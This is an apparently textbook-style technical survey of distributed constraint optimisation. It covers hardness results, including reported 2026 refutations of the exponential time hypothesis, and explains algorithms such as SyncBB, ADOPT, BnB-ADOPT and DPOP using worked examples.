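| Vertices per colour | Assignments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 36 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 24 | 3 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 3 | 6 |

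Removing any one of the six edges brings the optimum down to 0, because its two ends can then share a colour.

The DCOPs in this reduction have one variable per agent and only pairwise constraints, so these common simplifications do not make the problem easy. Limiting the number of neighbours does not help much either, because 3-colouring remains NP-complete on graphs in which no vertex has more than four.

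### Two values: Max-Cut

Max-Cut asks for a split of the vertices of a weighted graph into two groups that maximises the total weight of the edges between the groups. Richard Karp included it in his 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems, and it is NP-hard even if every edge has weight 1.

In the DCOP version of maximum cut, each vertex is an agent that chooses group 0 or 1. An edge of weight w adds w to the cost if its ends are in the same group, and to the cut otherwise. The cost is therefore the total weight minus the cut, so minimising the cost maximises the cut. For example, with four mutually connected vertices and weights of 1, two groups of two cut four of the six edges, for an optimal cost of 2.

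When constraints are pairwise and each agent has two possible values, it is easy to find an assignment with cost 0 or show that none exists. For example, if neighbours must differ and one agent takes the value 0, its neighbours must take 1, their neighbours 0, and so on until every agent has a value or some agent would need both. Finding the lowest cost is hard when a cost of 0 is impossible. With three values, even deciding whether the cost can be 0 is hard.

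### P versus NP in late 2026

These results rule out a fast algorithm for DCOPs only if P and NP differ. According to Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026), a news report of 23 November 2026, nobody had settled that question, though most researchers still believed that P and NP differ. A proof is a long way off, since even the far simpler task of showing that no quadratic-time algorithm solves the satisfiability problem (SAT) was out of reach in June, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

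The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger belief, was disproved in October 2026. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm that disproves the hypothesis. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is 2 to a power of order n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes another such algorithm, which an internal Anthropic model found independently.

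The result carries over to 3-colouring, because a graph with n vertices can be written as a 3-SAT problem with 3n yes/no variables, one for each colour at each vertex. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the result does not show that P equals NP. Raw Story does, however, quote the complexity theorist Ryan Williams as giving that possibility a little more weight than before.

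Nothing has changed for anyone with a DCOP to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer. Fortnow notes that it also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the core of what each depot solves in the routing examples. However, many lower bounds have lost their support because the assumption behind them is false, though they may still be true. They include results that colouring a graph of width w with d colours takes about d^w steps.

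### What distribution adds

Neither reduction depends on who holds the data. A single computer with all the cost tables would still have to solve the colouring problem. Modi likewise assumes a central solver when classifying resource allocation problems, and notes that this omits communication costs, delays, lost messages and limited radio range.

Search time still grows exponentially when the agents share the computation. If 60 agents, each with its own computer, divide the 2^60 assignments equally, the search takes 222 days instead of 36 years, but with 66 agents it takes 35 years.

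Distribution makes even trivial problems slower to solve. Suppose n agents form a ring, each agent has two possible values, and each pair of neighbours with the same value incurs a cost of 1. The optimum is 0 if n is even, because the agents can alternate values, and 1 if n is odd, because one pair must clash. A central computer only has to count the agents. An agent in the ring sees only two neighbours and two identical cost tables, whether n is even or odd, so information has to travel round the ring before any agent can tell which case it is in. In a ring of 100 agents, with 50 milliseconds per message, one circuit takes five seconds, during which most agents are waiting.

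These overheads can dominate in practice, but they do not put the problem in a harder complexity class. If privacy and bandwidth allowed, the agents could forward all their tables to one agent, and each table would cross at most n − 1 links.

Dec-POMDPs, the related model for sequences of actions with uncertain results, belong to a harder class. Fioretto and colleagues list them as NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which proofs can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A DCOP assignment has one value per variable, whereas a Dec-POMDP plan must give each agent an action for every sequence of observations it might have made, because the agents cannot freely pool what they see as they act. With two possible observations per step, a 30-step plan has 2^30 − 1 entries per agent, which is over a billion. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm,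 so they would remain hard even if P turned out to equal NP.

### Trees, rings and small width

A DCOP whose constraint graph is a tree is easy to solve. An agent with only one neighbour can work out its best reply to each of that neighbour's values, and the cost of that reply. The neighbour adds these costs to its own, and the first agent can then be removed. Repeating this step solves the whole problem by checking d² combinations per edge, where d is the number of values each agent can take. For 100 agents with ten values each, this means checking 99 × 100 = 9,900 combinations instead of 10^100 assignments.

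A ring is almost as easy to solve as a tree, because fixing the value of x1 leaves a chain, which is a tree. Solving the chain once for each value of x1 takes about n × d³ steps in total, or 2,700 for 100 agents with three values each. As a pseudo-tree, the ring is a chain from x1 down to xn with one back edge from xn to x1. From x3 on, every agent's separator consists of x1 and the agent directly above. The induced width is therefore 2 for any n, and a longer ring only adds more tables of the same size.

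The same method works on any graph. With induced width w, the largest table has d^w rows, and filling a row means trying d values, so the total work is about n × d^(w+1). DPOP, the dynamic-programming algorithm, exploits this. For 100 agents with three values each, the shape of the graph makes an enormous difference:

| Constraint graph | Smallest possible width | Rows in the largest table |
|---|---|---|
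| Tree | 1 | 3 |
| Ring | 2 | 9 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 10 | 59,049 |
| Every pair connected | 99 | about 2 × 10^47 |

A problem can be hard even when every agent has few neighbours. In a square grid, no agent has more than four, but the width equals the length of a side, so a 30 × 30 grid needs a table with 2 × 10^14 rows.

These widths assume the best ordering of the variables, and a bad ordering can make the width much larger. For example, if a hub has 20 neighbours that share no constraints with each other, the width is 1 with the hub at the root and 20 with the hub at the bottom of a chain. At width 20, three values per variable give a table of 3.5 billion rows. Finding the ordering of least width is NP-hard, as Stefan Arnborg, Derek Corneil and Andrzej Proskurowski proved in 1987. A worse ordering takes more time and memory but still gives an optimal answer, and simple rules of thumb often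 find a good ordering. For any fixed w, there is also a fast test of whether a graph has an ordering of width w or less.

Cost tables can make an instance easy too, even if the width is large. Suppose that each agent has to choose between two software versions, prefers one of them, and pays a penalty for every neighbour with the other version. This is Max-Cut with the penalties reversed, plus a private cost for each agent. A standard minimum-cut algorithm solves it quickly on any graph. The same algorithm works for all pairwise DCOPs with two values in which every table satisfies

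f(0,0) + f(1,1) ≤ f(0,1) + f(1,0).

The tables of the four-agent instance satisfy the inequality, since 1 + 0 ≤ 2 + 2. The Max-Cut tables don't, because the left side is 2w and the right side is 0.

### Modi's classes of resource allocation

Modi looked for properties that a modeller can recognise in the original problem, whereas width is a property of the finished DCOP. In Modi's model, each agent can carry out one operation at a time, such as switching on one radar head. Each task has one or more sets of operations, and agents complete it by carrying out every operation in any one set. Two sets conflict if they need the same agent.

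The difficulty depends on how much freedom each task allows and how far the tasks compete. A task may have a single set, accept any k operations from a pool, or have an arbitrary list of sets. In a strongly conflict-free problem, no two tasks ever draw on the same agent. In a weakly conflict-free problem, some choice of sets lets every task go ahead, but the agents may have to search for it. An over-constrained problem may have too few agents for all the tasks, and the aim is then to complete as many as possible. For t tasks and p operations, Modi's results are:

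| | One set per task | Any k from a pool | Arbitrary sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly conflict-free | order t | order t | order t |
| Weakly conflict-free | order t | order (t + p)³ | NP-complete |
| Over-constrained | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The cases of order t need no search. Either any choice of sets works, or there is only one choice to make.

In the middle cell, each target needs any three nearby sensors, and Modi solves this case as a network-flow problem. Each sensor can send one unit of flow through one of its radar heads to a target in range, and each target can pass on up to three units. The sensors can track all the targets if and only if the total flow can reach three times the number of targets. In the nine-sensor field, the targets worth 70 and 80 need six units and can get them. All four targets would need twelve units, but the nine sensors can supply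 at most nine, so the full field is over-constrained.

The hardness proof for arbitrary sets starts from 3-colouring. Each vertex becomes a task with three possible sets of agents, one per colour. Each edge has one agent per colour, and the task at either end needs that agent if it uses that colour. Neighbouring tasks can then both go ahead only if their colours differ.

Over-constrained problems are hard even when every task has a single set. Modi's proof uses the independent set problem, finding the largest group of vertices with no edges between them. Each vertex becomes a task, and each edge becomes an agent required by the tasks at both ends, so tasks can be carried out together exactly when their vertices form an independent set. For a ring of five vertices, the agents can complete only two of the five tasks.

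Modi modelled the conflict-free classes as constraint satisfaction problems and used a DCOP only for the over-constrained ones. In this scheme, the problems that need a DCOP are therefore those in the bottom row, where every entry is NP-complete.

### Approximate answers and local optima

Finding a nearly optimal answer can also be NP-hard. Suppose a fast algorithm guaranteed a cost of at most 100 times the optimum. On a 3-colourable graph the optimum is 0, and 100 times 0 is 0, so the algorithm would have to find a proper colouring. The same argument applies to any other factor, so no fast algorithm can give such a guarantee unless P equals NP. Under the same condition, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost within a fixed margin of the optimum. If the margin were 1,000, multiplying every cost by 1,001 would leave 0 as the only acceptable cost for a 3-colourable graph.

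Better guarantees are possible for the weight of the cut than for the cost. If agents choose in turn, and each joins the group that cuts more of the weight to those who have already chosen, they cut at least half the total weight. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm in 1995 that guarantees about 88% of the best cut. Johan Håstad later proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17, about 94%, is NP-hard.

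Such percentages depend on whether one measures the edges cut or the cost. In a ring of 100 agents, the best assignment cuts all 100 edges and costs 0. An assignment that cuts 88 edges achieves 88% of the best cut, but it costs 12, so the ratio of its cost to the optimum is infinite. Adding a constant to every cost, or switching from costs to utilities, leaves the best assignment unchanged but can turn a poor ratio into a good one.

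Even a local optimum can be hard to reach. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding one for weighted Max-Cut, where a move switches a single vertex to the other group, is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems where the goal is a solution that no single move improves, and where a fast algorithm can find an improving move whenever one exists. Any fast algorithm for finding a locally optimal cut would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PLS. On some graphs and from some starting points, every sequence of improving switches that reaches a local optimum is exponentially long. The result applies directly to DCOPs, because a switch corresponds to one agent changing its value.

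Exponentially long sequences of improving moves need costs with many digits. If all costs are whole numbers, each improvement lowers the total by at least 1, so agents that start from a total of C make at most C improving moves. With unit weights, the number of moves cannot exceed the number of edges. PLS-completeness is also a weaker kind of hardness than NP-hardness. A local optimum always exists, and finding one can be NP-hard only if every "no" answer to an NP problem has a short proof, as every "yes" answer does.

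### Typical instances

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P equals NP, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem is slow on some family of ever larger instances. Those instances may not resemble the meeting or parcel problems people need to solve, and a random instance may be easy.

A 3-colouring of a random graph is usually easy to find when the graph has few edges, and a search usually reaches a contradiction early when it has many. The slowest cases cluster in between, at around 4.7 neighbours per vertex, where random graphs change from mostly colourable to mostly uncolourable. High density helps less in a DCOP, because after ruling out a cost of 0, the agents still have to find the smallest number of clashes.

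Long sequences of local improvements also depend on exact edge weights. Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin proved in 2014 that adding a little random noise to the weights in Max-Cut reduces the expected number of switches from exponential in the worst case to at most about n^(c log n), for some constant c. This bound is still more than polynomial, but far below exponential.

Easy test problems can also mislead, as with ADOPT, whose speed on graph colouring did not carry over to meeting scheduling.

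## Finding the optimum by distributed search

To be sure that an assignment is optimal, the agents have to rule out all the others, but search algorithms do this without visiting each one. The cost of a partial assignment is a lower bound on the cost of its completions. Once this bound reaches the cost of a complete assignment that the agents have already found, they can skip those completions. Every algorithm in this section relies on this idea. They differ mainly in how many agents work at the same time and which partial assignment the agents try next.

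### Synchronous branch and bound

The simplest distributed version is synchronous branch and bound (SyncBB), which Hirayama and Yokoo introduced in 1997. The agents are arranged in a fixed order and pass a single message up and down the line. The message holds the partial assignment, its cost, and the lowest cost of any complete assignment found so far. On receiving the message, an agent tries its first value and adds the cost of its constraints with earlier agents to the cost of the partial assignment. If the total is below the lowest cost found so far, it passes the message on. Otherwise it tries its next value. When it has no values left, it returns the message to the agent before it, which then tries its next value.

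On the four-agent instance, with the order x1 to x4 and 0 before 1, the search goes as follows:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | new best: 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | rejected |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | | 5 | cut |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | | 5 | cut |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | 4 | cut |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | | 5 | cut |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | | 4 | cut |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | | 4 | cut |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | new best: 2 |
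| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | new best: 0 |

Agent x3 cuts six of its eight branches, so x4 has to evaluate only four of the 16 complete assignments. Agent x3 makes three of these cuts when the cost is exactly 4, because another assignment with that cost would be no improvement. The amount of search depends heavily on whether the agents happen to try good values first. If they tried 1 first, they would reach a cost of 0, the lowest possible, on the first pass.

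SyncBB needs very little memory, but only one agent works at a time. The search above takes 16 messages, sent one after another, including the three that carry the result back to x1. Agents may also have to communicate with agents that are not their neighbours, as x3 does with x4.

### Asking for bounds in parallel

SyncBB also prunes branches late, because its bound covers only the agents that already have values. When x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, the cost so far is 2, which is below the best cost of 4, so the search continues. SyncBB can rule out the branch only after x3 has tried both its values.

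Asynchronous forward bounding (AFB) finds this out earlier. An agent that has just added its value sends copies of the partial assignment to every agent that doesn't have a value yet. Each replies with the least it would have to add, and the sender adds the replies to the total so far. In this case x3 would add at least 2 and x4 at least 0, so the bound is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and x2 can close the branch itself. With x1 at 1 and x2 at 0, the bound is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and x2 can close that branch too. No constraint counts twice, because each agent reports only on its own constraints with agents that already have values.

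In asynchronous forward bounding (AFB), the agents still take their values in order, but they calculate the bounds at the same time. Gershman, Meisels and Zivan (2014), in *Asynchronous Forward Bounding for Distributed COPs*, first published in 2009, found AFB many orders of magnitude faster than synchronous branch and bound. They also observed a phase transition as they tightened the constraints, like the one known from centralised solvers that check for conflicts ahead of the search. An improved version, AFB-BJ, can jump back over several agents at once when changing the nearest ones could not help.

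Concurrent forward bounding (ConcFB), which Netzer, Grubshtein and Meisels published in 2012, runs several such searches at the same time. The first agent starts one search for each of its values, and all the searches share the best cost found so far. On the four-agent instance, x1 would start one search with its value set to 0 and another with it set to 1. As soon as the search with x1 = 1 found the assignment with a cost of 0, the agents could abandon the other. According to Fioretto and colleagues, AFB outperformed ADOPT in its designers' tests, and ConcFB outperformed AFB. AFB and ConcFB both broadcast messages to agents that share no constraint with the sender, so neither works where agents can reach only their neighbours.

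### How ADOPT works

ADOPT (Asynchronous Distributed Optimization) keeps all the agents working while they communicate only with neighbours. Modi and colleagues explain that this is difficult with branch and bound because an agent changes its value only when it has proof that the current one cannot lead to the optimum. That proof depends on costs from all over the network, which must be collected first. An ADOPT agent changes its value as soon as another might be better, given the information it has received so far, so it may have to change back later.

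The agents first arrange themselves in a pseudo-tree. For the four-agent instance, x1 is the root, x2 is its child, and x3 and x4 are the children of x2. They then send three kinds of message while they search:

- VALUE, which gives the sender's current value, goes to every neighbour lower in the tree.
- COST goes from child to parent and gives a lower and an upper bound on the cost of the child's subtree.
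- THRESHOLD goes from parent to child and tells the child how high its lower bound may rise before it should change its value.

A subtree's cost depends on the values chosen above it. Each COST message therefore includes its context, the list of higher agents' values for which the bounds hold.

For each of its values d, an agent calculates

LB(d) = δ(d) + the sum of its children's lower bounds for d,

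UB(d) = δ(d) + the sum of its children's upper bounds for d,

where δ(d) is the cost of its own constraints with agents above it. Until a child reports, its lower bound counts as 0 and its upper bound as infinity. The smallest LB(d) and the smallest UB(d) are the two bounds that the agent sends to its parent. They need not belong to the same value, or to the value the agent currently holds. An agent at the bottom of the tree has no children, so its two bounds are always equal.

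Every agent has a threshold that starts at 0 and rises whenever the agent's smallest lower bound, LB(d), exceeds it. If the lower bound of its current value exceeds the threshold, the agent switches to the value with the smallest lower bound, which makes this a best-first search.

An agent stores its children's bounds for only one context at a time. When a higher agent's value changes, the agent resets the bounds that depended on that value, lower bounds to 0 and upper bounds to infinity, and keeps the rest. It therefore stores one context and a few numbers for each combination of value and child. Storing the bounds for every context could take exponential space.

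### ADOPT on the four-agent instance

Suppose that all agents start at 0 and that every message arrives in the round after it was sent. The brackets give the lower and upper bounds in the COST messages:

| Round | Values of x1, x2, x3, x4 | x2 to x1 | x3 to x2 | x4 to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | | | |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | [1, ∞] | [2, 2] | [1, 1] |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | [2, 4] | [2, 2] | [1, 1] |
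| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | [0, ∞] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |

In round 2, each agent has received the values of the agents above it. For x3, staying at 0 costs 2 and switching would cost 4. For x4, staying costs 1 and switching would cost 2. So far, x2 can count only the cost of its constraint with x1, so it reports a lower bound of 1 and no upper bound.

In round 3, x1 learns that choosing 0 will cost at least 1. Its lower bound for 1 is still 0, so it switches to 1. Meanwhile, x2 adds its own cost to its children's reports and finds that 0 costs exactly 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Its lower bound for 1 is only 2, so it also switches. Neither agent knows that the other has switched. The report x2 sends in this round is still based on x1 being 0, but its context records this, so x1 stores the bounds under the right value.

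The new value of x1 reaches x2 in round 4. The bounds from x3 were calculated with x1 at 0, so x2 discards them, but it keeps those from x4, which do not depend on x1. By now x3 and x4 have also received the new values, and both switch to 1 at no cost. In round 5, x2 can report that the cost is exactly 0. In round 6, x1's upper and lower bounds are both 0, so it ends the search.

The agents have escaped from the local optimum at all zeros. They could do so because x1 moved without waiting for evidence of an improvement. Modi traces a run of the same instance in which some messages arrive late, and it reaches the same answer. (At one point the printed trace gives x2 an upper bound of 3 where the rules give 5, but this does not affect the outcome.)

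Agents that work from old information waste some of their effort. For example, the report that x3 sends in round 3 is already out of date when it arrives. According to Fioretto and colleagues, Peri and Meisels concluded in 2013 that inconsistent views can slow an algorithm and increase message traffic, and that some algorithms benefit from a little synchronisation.

### Returning to an abandoned assignment

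This run is too short to show what the thresholds are for. In a larger problem, agents often leave a partial assignment because another looks better, then return to it when the other turns out worse. By then the detailed bounds are gone, but the parent still has their total.

In Modi's example, an agent has two children, whose lower bounds are 4 and 6, and only one possible value, which has a cost of 1. It reports a lower bound of 11 to its parent. The parent then changes its value, the agent discards its children's bounds, and later the parent changes back. The parent sends a threshold of 11 so that the subtree doesn't have to work its way up from 0 again. After subtracting its own cost of 1, the agent has 10 to divide between its children, but it has no record of how the cost was split, so it guesses, say 10 for the first child and 0 for the second.

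The guess is risky because the first child could accept a solution that costs 10 when one that costs 4 might exist. But the second child cannot find a solution below 6 and reports this, so the agent raises the second child's share to 6 and lowers the first child's to 4. Whenever one child's share is too high, another's is too low, and the report from the child with too little leads the agent to correct both.

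### Why ADOPT ends at the optimum

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the bounds are always correct for their context. At the bottom of the tree, both bounds equal the exact cost. Higher up, an agent adds its own cost to correct bounds from its children, and each child reports to only one parent, so no cost is counted twice. By induction, the optimal cost of every subtree lies between its two bounds.

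The second step shows that the search ends. While an agent's context stays fixed, its lower bound can only rise and its upper bound can only fall, and neither can pass the optimal cost. The root has no agents above it, so its context never changes. Its threshold always equals its lower bound, and the search ends when the threshold meets the upper bound. Since the optimal cost lies between the two bounds, both must then equal it. The root fixes its value and tells its children to finish, and each agent below does the same.

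### The first experiments

Modi and colleagues tested ADOPT in 2003 on 3-colouring problems, with a cost of 1 for each clash. They used sparse graphs with two edges per agent and denser ones with three, and averaged the results over 25 random instances of each size. To find out where any speed-up came from, they also built SynchID, which uses lower bounds as ADOPT does but lets only one agent work at a time.

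| Graphs | Agents | Compared with | ADOPT needed fewer cycles by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two edges per agent | 14 | SyncBB | 100 |
| | 25 | SynchID | 7 |
| | 40 | SynchID | 8 |
| Three edges per agent | 14 | SyncBB | about 10 |
| | 18 | SyncBB | at least 18 |
| | 18 | SynchID | 2.2 |
| | 25 | SynchID | 2.4 |

The comparison with SynchID isolates the gain from working in parallel. This gain is much smaller on the denser graphs, probably because their pseudo-trees have fewer independent branches. Modi and colleagues found similar results when they gave the edges random weights from 1 to 10. The total number of messages per cycle grew only linearly with the number of agents.

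Measuring in cycles favours ADOPT somewhat, because all its agents can work in each cycle, whereas only one does in SyncBB. In the dissertation, Modi therefore also timed the three algorithms on a single processor, where parallel work brings no benefit. ADOPT was still much faster than SyncBB and took about as long as SynchID, so much of its lead over SyncBB came from its search strategy, at least on these problems.

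### Depth-first search with the same messages

*BnB-ADOPT* (Yeoh, Felner and Koenig, 2010) keeps ADOPT's pseudo-tree, bounds and modest memory use but replaces best-first search with depth-first branch and bound. An agent tries another value only when the lower bound for its current value reaches the cost of the best solution it has found for the current context. Thresholds, which start at infinity, also have a new purpose. A parent uses them to tell a child when the cost of the child's subtree has become too high to be worth pursuing.

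The change saves work because agents finish with one option before they start on the next. ADOPT's agents move back and forth between options that look almost equally good, and each time they rebuild bounds they had discarded. Yeoh and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has the same graph as the four-agent instance, but larger and less regular costs. In a simplified, centralised version, best-first search takes 15 steps and depth-first search takes 12. Best-first search opens the branch in which the first two agents choose 1, drops it for one that looks better, and later spends two steps rebuilding it. Depth-first search never has to rebuild a branch, although it explores some partial assignments that best-first search skips.

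On the four-agent instance, ADOPT is faster than BnB-ADOPT, taking six rounds instead of nine under the same assumptions as before. In BnB-ADOPT, agent x1 stays at 0 until x2 has shown that no assignment with x1 = 0 costs less than 4, and it switches to 1 only in round 6. In ADOPT, x1 switches in round 3 and never has to switch back.

BnB-ADOPT is usually faster than ADOPT on larger problems. Yeoh and colleagues tested colouring problems with 5 to 15 vertices, sensor problems with 4 to 15 targets and meeting problems with 5 to 20 meetings, and averaged the results over 50 instances for each setting. Both algorithms began with lower bounds from a quick calculation that ignored the back edges. BnB-ADOPT was up to ten times faster than ADOPT, and its lead grew with the size of the problem and the range of the costs. On most of the problems it was about as fast as NCBB, an earlier branch-and-bound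 algorithm for pseudo-trees. NCBB did better on dense graphs when communication was fast, because its agents also send bounds along the back edges.

ADOPT needed fewer cycles when all the costs were 0 or 1. Most of the 2003 experiments used such costs, so the good results for best-first search there are weaker evidence of how it performs on problems with a wide range of costs.

The quality of the starting bounds also matters. In a test on sensor problems with four targets, Yeoh and colleagues scaled the starting bounds down to as little as half their calculated values. ADOPT could beat BnB-ADOPT with the full bounds, but weaker bounds slowed it down much more, and its agents returned to old contexts far more often. Good starting bounds are hard to get for large, complex problems, which favours depth-first search. Gutierrez, Meseguer and Yeoh later combined the two search strategies in an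 algorithm called ADOPT(k).

### Stopping early with a guarantee

The bounds also let agents stop before they reach the optimum, with a known limit on how far their solution is from it. In ADOPT, the user chooses a margin b, and the root sets its threshold to b above its lower bound, or to its upper bound if that is lower. The search ends, as usual, when the threshold equals the upper bound. The solution's cost is then at most b above the lower bound, and so at most b above the optimum.

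With b = 4 on the four-agent instance, x1 stays at 0 in round 3 because the lower bound of 1 is below its threshold of 4. In round 4 it learns that the agents have a solution that costs 4, and the search ends with all zeros, two rounds sooner than before. The solution's cost exceeds the optimum by the full margin allowed. With b = 3, a cost of 4 would be too high, and x1 would have to try 1.

On the denser colouring problems with 18 agents, Modi and colleagues found that a margin of 5 clashes cut the search to under 200 cycles, a 35th of the time needed for the optimum. Solutions are usually much better than the guarantee. With a margin of 3, ADOPT found the optimum in 90 per cent of the instances and was one clash away in the others.

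A fixed margin is hard to choose without some idea of the optimal cost, since an extra cost of 10 may be trivial or large. Yeoh and colleagues therefore added two ways to set a relative limit in BnB-ADOPT. One ends the search once the upper bound is at most p times the lower bound. The other multiplies the starting lower bounds by a weight w and then searches as usual. The inflated bounds make agents give up on options sooner, and the final cost is at most w times the optimum.

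The weighted version worked best. On colouring problems with ten vertices, it reached solutions about 5 per cent above the optimum in 18 per cent of the cycles needed for an exact answer. The fixed margin took 30 per cent and the direct relative limit 35 per cent. When the limit was three times the optimal cost, all three methods found solutions that cost less than 1.3 times the optimum on average. Relative limits do not help if the optimum is 0, as in the four-agent instance.

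### Partial centralisation

OptAPO (Optimal Asynchronous Partial Overlay), which Mailler and Lesser published in 2004, lets agents hand parts of the problem to a mediator. When neighbouring agents have conflicting values, the one with the highest priority becomes the mediator. It collects the constraints of the agents involved, solves their part of the problem by ordinary branch and bound, and proposes new values. If solutions from overlapping parts still conflict, the mediators take in more agents and try again.

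Local computation replaces many rounds of messages, and OptAPO beat ADOPT on simple combinatorial problems. But mediators whose parts of the problem overlap can duplicate each other's work, and in the worst case one mediator solves the whole problem. In the four-agent instance, this would happen immediately if x2 became the mediator, because the other three agents are all its neighbours. The agents also give up some privacy, because the mediator sees constraints that are not its own.

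The original version had a more basic flaw. Mediators working at the same time could interfere with each other, so the algorithm could miss the optimum it was supposed to guarantee. Grinshpoun and Meisels published a corrected version in 2008.

### Little memory, many messages

Except for mediators, agents in these algorithms need little memory. An agent in SyncBB, AFB or ConcFB stores about one value per variable. An agent in ADOPT also stores bounds for each of its values and children. DPOP, by contrast, sends few messages, but their size can grow exponentially with the induced width.

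Search algorithms use little memory but may need many messages. In the worst case, the number of messages grows as d^n for n agents with d values each. A shallow pseudo-tree reduces this considerably. Suppose that 63 agents with two values each form a six-level tree in which every agent above the bottom level has two children. Each agent at the bottom then faces at most 2^5 = 32 combinations of values above it. If the same agents form a chain, the last one may face 2^62, or about 4.6 × 10^18. Bounds usually eliminate most of these combinations, but no algorithm in this family can guarantee it.

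Later complete algorithms improve the bounds or handle more kinds of problem. *GDBA Revisited* (2025), a paper on local search, cites two examples. One is a form of forward bounding that runs on pseudo-trees, and the other is PT-ISABB (2019), which solves problems where a constraint can have different costs for the agents it involves. Both are still exponential in the worst case. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (2026) shows how any complete algorithm can produce an optimal satellite schedule if all future changes are known in advance, but it uses an incomplete solver for its large instances because an exponential-time search is not feasible.

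## Finding the optimum by dynamic programming

Search algorithms need many messages because the agents try combinations one after another and keep little of what they learn. In dynamic programming, each agent works out its best value for every combination of values the agents above it could take, and sends the resulting costs to its parent in a single table. The standard algorithm of this kind is DPOP (Distributed Pseudotree Optimization Procedure), which Petcu and Faltings described in 2005 for maximising utility. It works the same way for minimising costs.

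DPOP has three phases. First, the agents arrange themselves in a pseudo-tree. They then pass tables of costs, called UTIL messages, from the bottom of the tree up to the root. Finally, they pass the chosen values back down in VALUE messages.

### Starting with a tree

DPOP is simplest when the constraint graph is a tree. Suppose the four-agent instance had no constraint between x1 and x3, so that x3 shared a constraint only with x2. If x2 chooses 0, x3's best choice is also 0, at a cost of 1. If x2 chooses 1, x3 can choose 1 at no cost. Agent x3 therefore sends x2 the table (1, 0), with one entry for each value of x2. Agent x4 is in the same position and sends the same table.

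Agent x2 adds both tables to the cost of its own constraint with x1. If x1 is 0, x2 can choose 0 at a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, or 1 at a cost of 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. If x1 is 1, the two options cost 4 and 0. Agent x2 keeps the lower cost in each case and sends (2, 0) to x1, which chooses 1. On a tree, no table needs more than one entry for each value of the parent.

### Adding the back edge

With the back edge between x1 and x3 restored, the table that x3 sends needs a second dimension, for x1:

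| x1 | x2 | Cost if x3 = 0 | Cost if x3 = 1 | Sent to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Agent x4 still sends (1, 0). Agent x2 now adds up the costs for every combination of x1 and x2:

| x1 | x2 | Constraint with x1 | From x3 | From x4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
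| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest total is 4 when x1 = 0 and 0 when x1 = 1, so x2 sends (4, 0) to x1. Petcu (2007), in *A Class of Algorithms for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, calls the two operations JOIN and PROJECT. JOIN adds tables together, and PROJECT removes the agent's own variable by keeping only its best option for each combination of the other variables' values.

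The root, x1, chooses 1 and sends this value to x2. Agent x2 looks up its best reply, which is also 1, and sends both values to x3 and its own value to x4. Agents x3 and x4 both choose 1, for a total cost of 0. The agents cannot get stuck at all zeros, because none of them chooses a value until the root has the lowest total cost that each of its options allows.

Once the tree is built, this takes three UTIL messages, with eight entries in total, and three VALUE messages. The largest table sent has four entries. SyncBB, which needs no tree, took 16 messages on the same instance.

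### Few messages, large tables

To build the tree, the agents choose a root, which sends a token to one of its neighbours. An agent that receives the token for the first time makes the sender its parent and adds its name to a list in the token. Any other neighbour already on the list must be higher in the tree, so the constraint with it is a back edge. The agent then passes the token to each of its unvisited neighbours in turn before returning it to its parent. A common rule of thumb for keeping the width small is to start with the agent that has the most neighbours and always visit the best-connected neighbour next.

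The token crosses each constraint once in each direction, which takes 2m messages for m pairwise constraints. A tree of n agents has n − 1 edges, and each carries one UTIL and one VALUE message. The total is therefore 2m + 2(n − 1), or 14 for the four-agent instance. (In the 2005 version, agents also send VALUE messages along back edges, but the total is still linear in the numbers of agents and constraints.)

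The table an agent sends up the tree has one dimension for each agent in its separator. An agent at the bottom has constraints only with agents above it, and these form its separator. Any other agent combines its children's tables with its own constraints to agents above, so the combined table covers its children's separators, its own neighbours above, and itself. Removing its own variable leaves exactly its separator. With d values per variable and induced width w, the largest table sent therefore has d^w entries.

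The answer is optimal because only the lower of a constraint's two agents adds the constraint's cost. Each constraint therefore counts exactly once, and every table gives the exact lowest cost of the subtree below.

A back edge enlarges only the tables between its two ends, because the agent at the upper end removes the extra dimension. Several back edges add more than one dimension to the same table only where the paths between their ends overlap and their upper ends are different agents.

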